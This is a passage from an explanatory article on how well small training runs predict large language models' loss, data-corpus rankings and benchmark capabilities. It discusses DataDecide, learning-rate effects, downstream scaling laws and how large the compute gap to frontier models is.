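| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55% → 80% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
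| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% |

A high signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee that small models can predict how a benchmark will rank corpora for large models. SQuAD has a higher ratio than ARC-Easy on the usual score, but small models predict its ranking little better than chance. The signal depends only on the best and worst corpora, so one very bad corpus can raise it even if the others are hard to tell apart.

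Heineman and colleagues' definition compares small and large models on the same measure, so the 77% for GSM8K describes how well small runs predict which corpus gives the correct answers a higher probability at 1 billion parameters. It doesn't measure how well they predict which corpus leads to more solved problems, which is what a developer wants to know. Magnusson and colleagues likewise got above 80% on mathematics only when they also changed the measure for the large models.

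Dropping MMLU's noisiest subjects and keeping only 16 raised its decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Averaging each model's scores over its last checkpoints, at both model sizes, raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%.

### When the learning rate picks the winner

All the *DataDecide* models of a given size used the same hyperparameters, whatever corpus they trained on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers tune a large model's hyperparameters for the corpus they have chosen. A comparison should therefore identify the corpus that gives the best result after tuning, but fixed settings may favour whichever corpus they happen to suit.

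Researchers trained separate 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the model trained on the original corpus had lower loss and scored better on a set of benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the model trained on the stricter version did better on both.

A single training step shows how this can happen. The step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, minus a correction for the curvature of the loss, proportional to η². Suppose one step reduces the loss by 10η − 400η² with corpus A and by 9η − 200η² with corpus B. At η = 0.001, A reduces the loss more (0.0096 against 0.0088), but at η = 0.01, B does (0.07 against 0.06).

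Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, instead of the usual rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, to make the curvature term negligible. They tested this on 23 corpora and three model families, tuning the large models separately for each corpus. The rank correlation between the small and large models rose from below 0.75 at standard rates to above 0.92. They also proved that, in a simplified network, a small enough learning rate preserves the order of two datasets if the network is wide enough.

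The study's more than 20,000 training runs provide strong evidence that fixed settings can mislead. The remedy is less certain because, as the researchers say, the loss at a tiny learning rate mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. Most of their comparisons used validation text from the Pile, a large public collection, and ten of the 23 corpora were mixtures of parts of the Pile. The method might do worse at recognising a corpus that teaches something useful but differs from the validation text. Rankings on five benchmarks also improved, which partly addresses this concern.

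The study does not show that *DataDecide*'s 80% is too high or too low, because that figure measures agreement between small and large models that both used preset hyperparameters. Nobody has measured how often the same small runs would predict the winning corpus if the large models were tuned for each corpus.

### Capabilities

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. A common method adds a second formula, such as

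accuracy = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the validation loss. Researchers fit it to small models and read off the accuracy at the loss they expect for the large one.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this approach. Performance improved smoothly enough to fit a scaling law on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

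The trends also depended on choices that seem unimportant. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus appeared to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to improve faster when they measured loss on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, one team found an irregular trend and another found a clean one, although both used several of the same corpora. The second team offered more answer choices, among other differences.

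The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one kind of formula, so it isn't an estimate of how often capabilities in general are predictable. A task can also appear to have no trend because the models tested cover too narrow a range. BoolQ showed no clear trend in one set of experiments but did in the other, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

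Several groups have since proposed such methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law when modeled directly from training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead looks for substitute measures that predict accuracy after about 18 times as much training. It also says that a direct law of this kind works once models score above chance on a task, which excludes abilities that small models lack.

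*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses those abilities. It gives models varying amounts of help with each problem and fits a single law relating accuracy to both model size and amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with more help, even in models that score near zero without it, so researchers can estimate how a larger model would do unaided. In the paper's main example, a law fitted only to the same models' unaided scores overestimated accuracy. This method is the most direct answer to Lourie, Hu and Cho, but it assumes that help and size combine in the same way in larger models.

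Heineman and colleagues used models with at most 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. On GSM8K, the prediction was off by 38.6% of the true score, but when they measured performance in bits per byte instead, the error was 5.9%. Switching to bits per byte reduced the error on about three quarters of the 30 tests, but on SQuAD it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

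All these predictions concern base models or a fixed training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and preference training can change a model's scores considerably without changing its pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of the average.

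### The path of training

Two training runs can also resemble each other in how their weights move. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) measures how well a network's recent updates predict its next ones. It covers 30 combinations of architecture and optimiser trained on small photographs, and public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

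One of their measures is the share of weights that keep moving in the same direction. For Pythia, they compared the sign of each weight's change over 1,000 steps with the sign of its change over the next 5,000. Chance alone would give a share of 50%. In the 70-million-parameter model, the share for the large weight matrices soon fell below 50%, so these weights tended to reverse direction.

Biases and normalisation parameters, which make up a small part of a network, were more predictable than the large matrices in 29 of 32 training runs by this measure, and in all 32 by a more elaborate one. This pattern held for both photographs and text, but the level of predictability changed with the architecture and optimiser. The researchers advise against comparing levels between photographs and text because they grouped the weights and spaced the checkpoints differently for the two.

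A small run might therefore show which parts of a larger network will move most predictably, but the study did not test this. It predicts each part of a run from the part before it, and its measurements require the later checkpoints. Wang, Tang and Qi say their results do not establish whether the pattern extends to larger models.

### How large the large models are

The target models had 268 million parameters in the study of loss, at most 1 billion in both studies of data, and 13 billion in Heineman and colleagues' longest extrapolation. Allen-Zhu's test of Canon layers reached 8 billion. By the usual formula, training the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 5 trillion tokens took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Training Grok 4 took about 1,300 times as many operations as that, and about 700,000 times as many as the largest *DataDecide* models, which used 7 × 10²⁰.

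Frontier developers have the models needed to close this gap, but they have not published the comparison. Meta used scaling laws to compare candidate data mixes for Llama 3, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes an early attempt to predict task performance from scale. As Magnusson and colleagues point out, developers usually support their method by showing that the large model they chose to train performed well or scored close to the prediction. Neither result shows how the rejected options would have performed at full scale, so nobody can use it to calculate decision accuracy.

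Agreement between small runs and frontier models therefore has to be extrapolated too. *DataDecide*'s 80% figure comes from comparing models across a factor of about 44 in compute. A developer who relied on it to choose data for a model the size of Grok 4 would be assuming that the ranking also holds across a further factor of 700,000.
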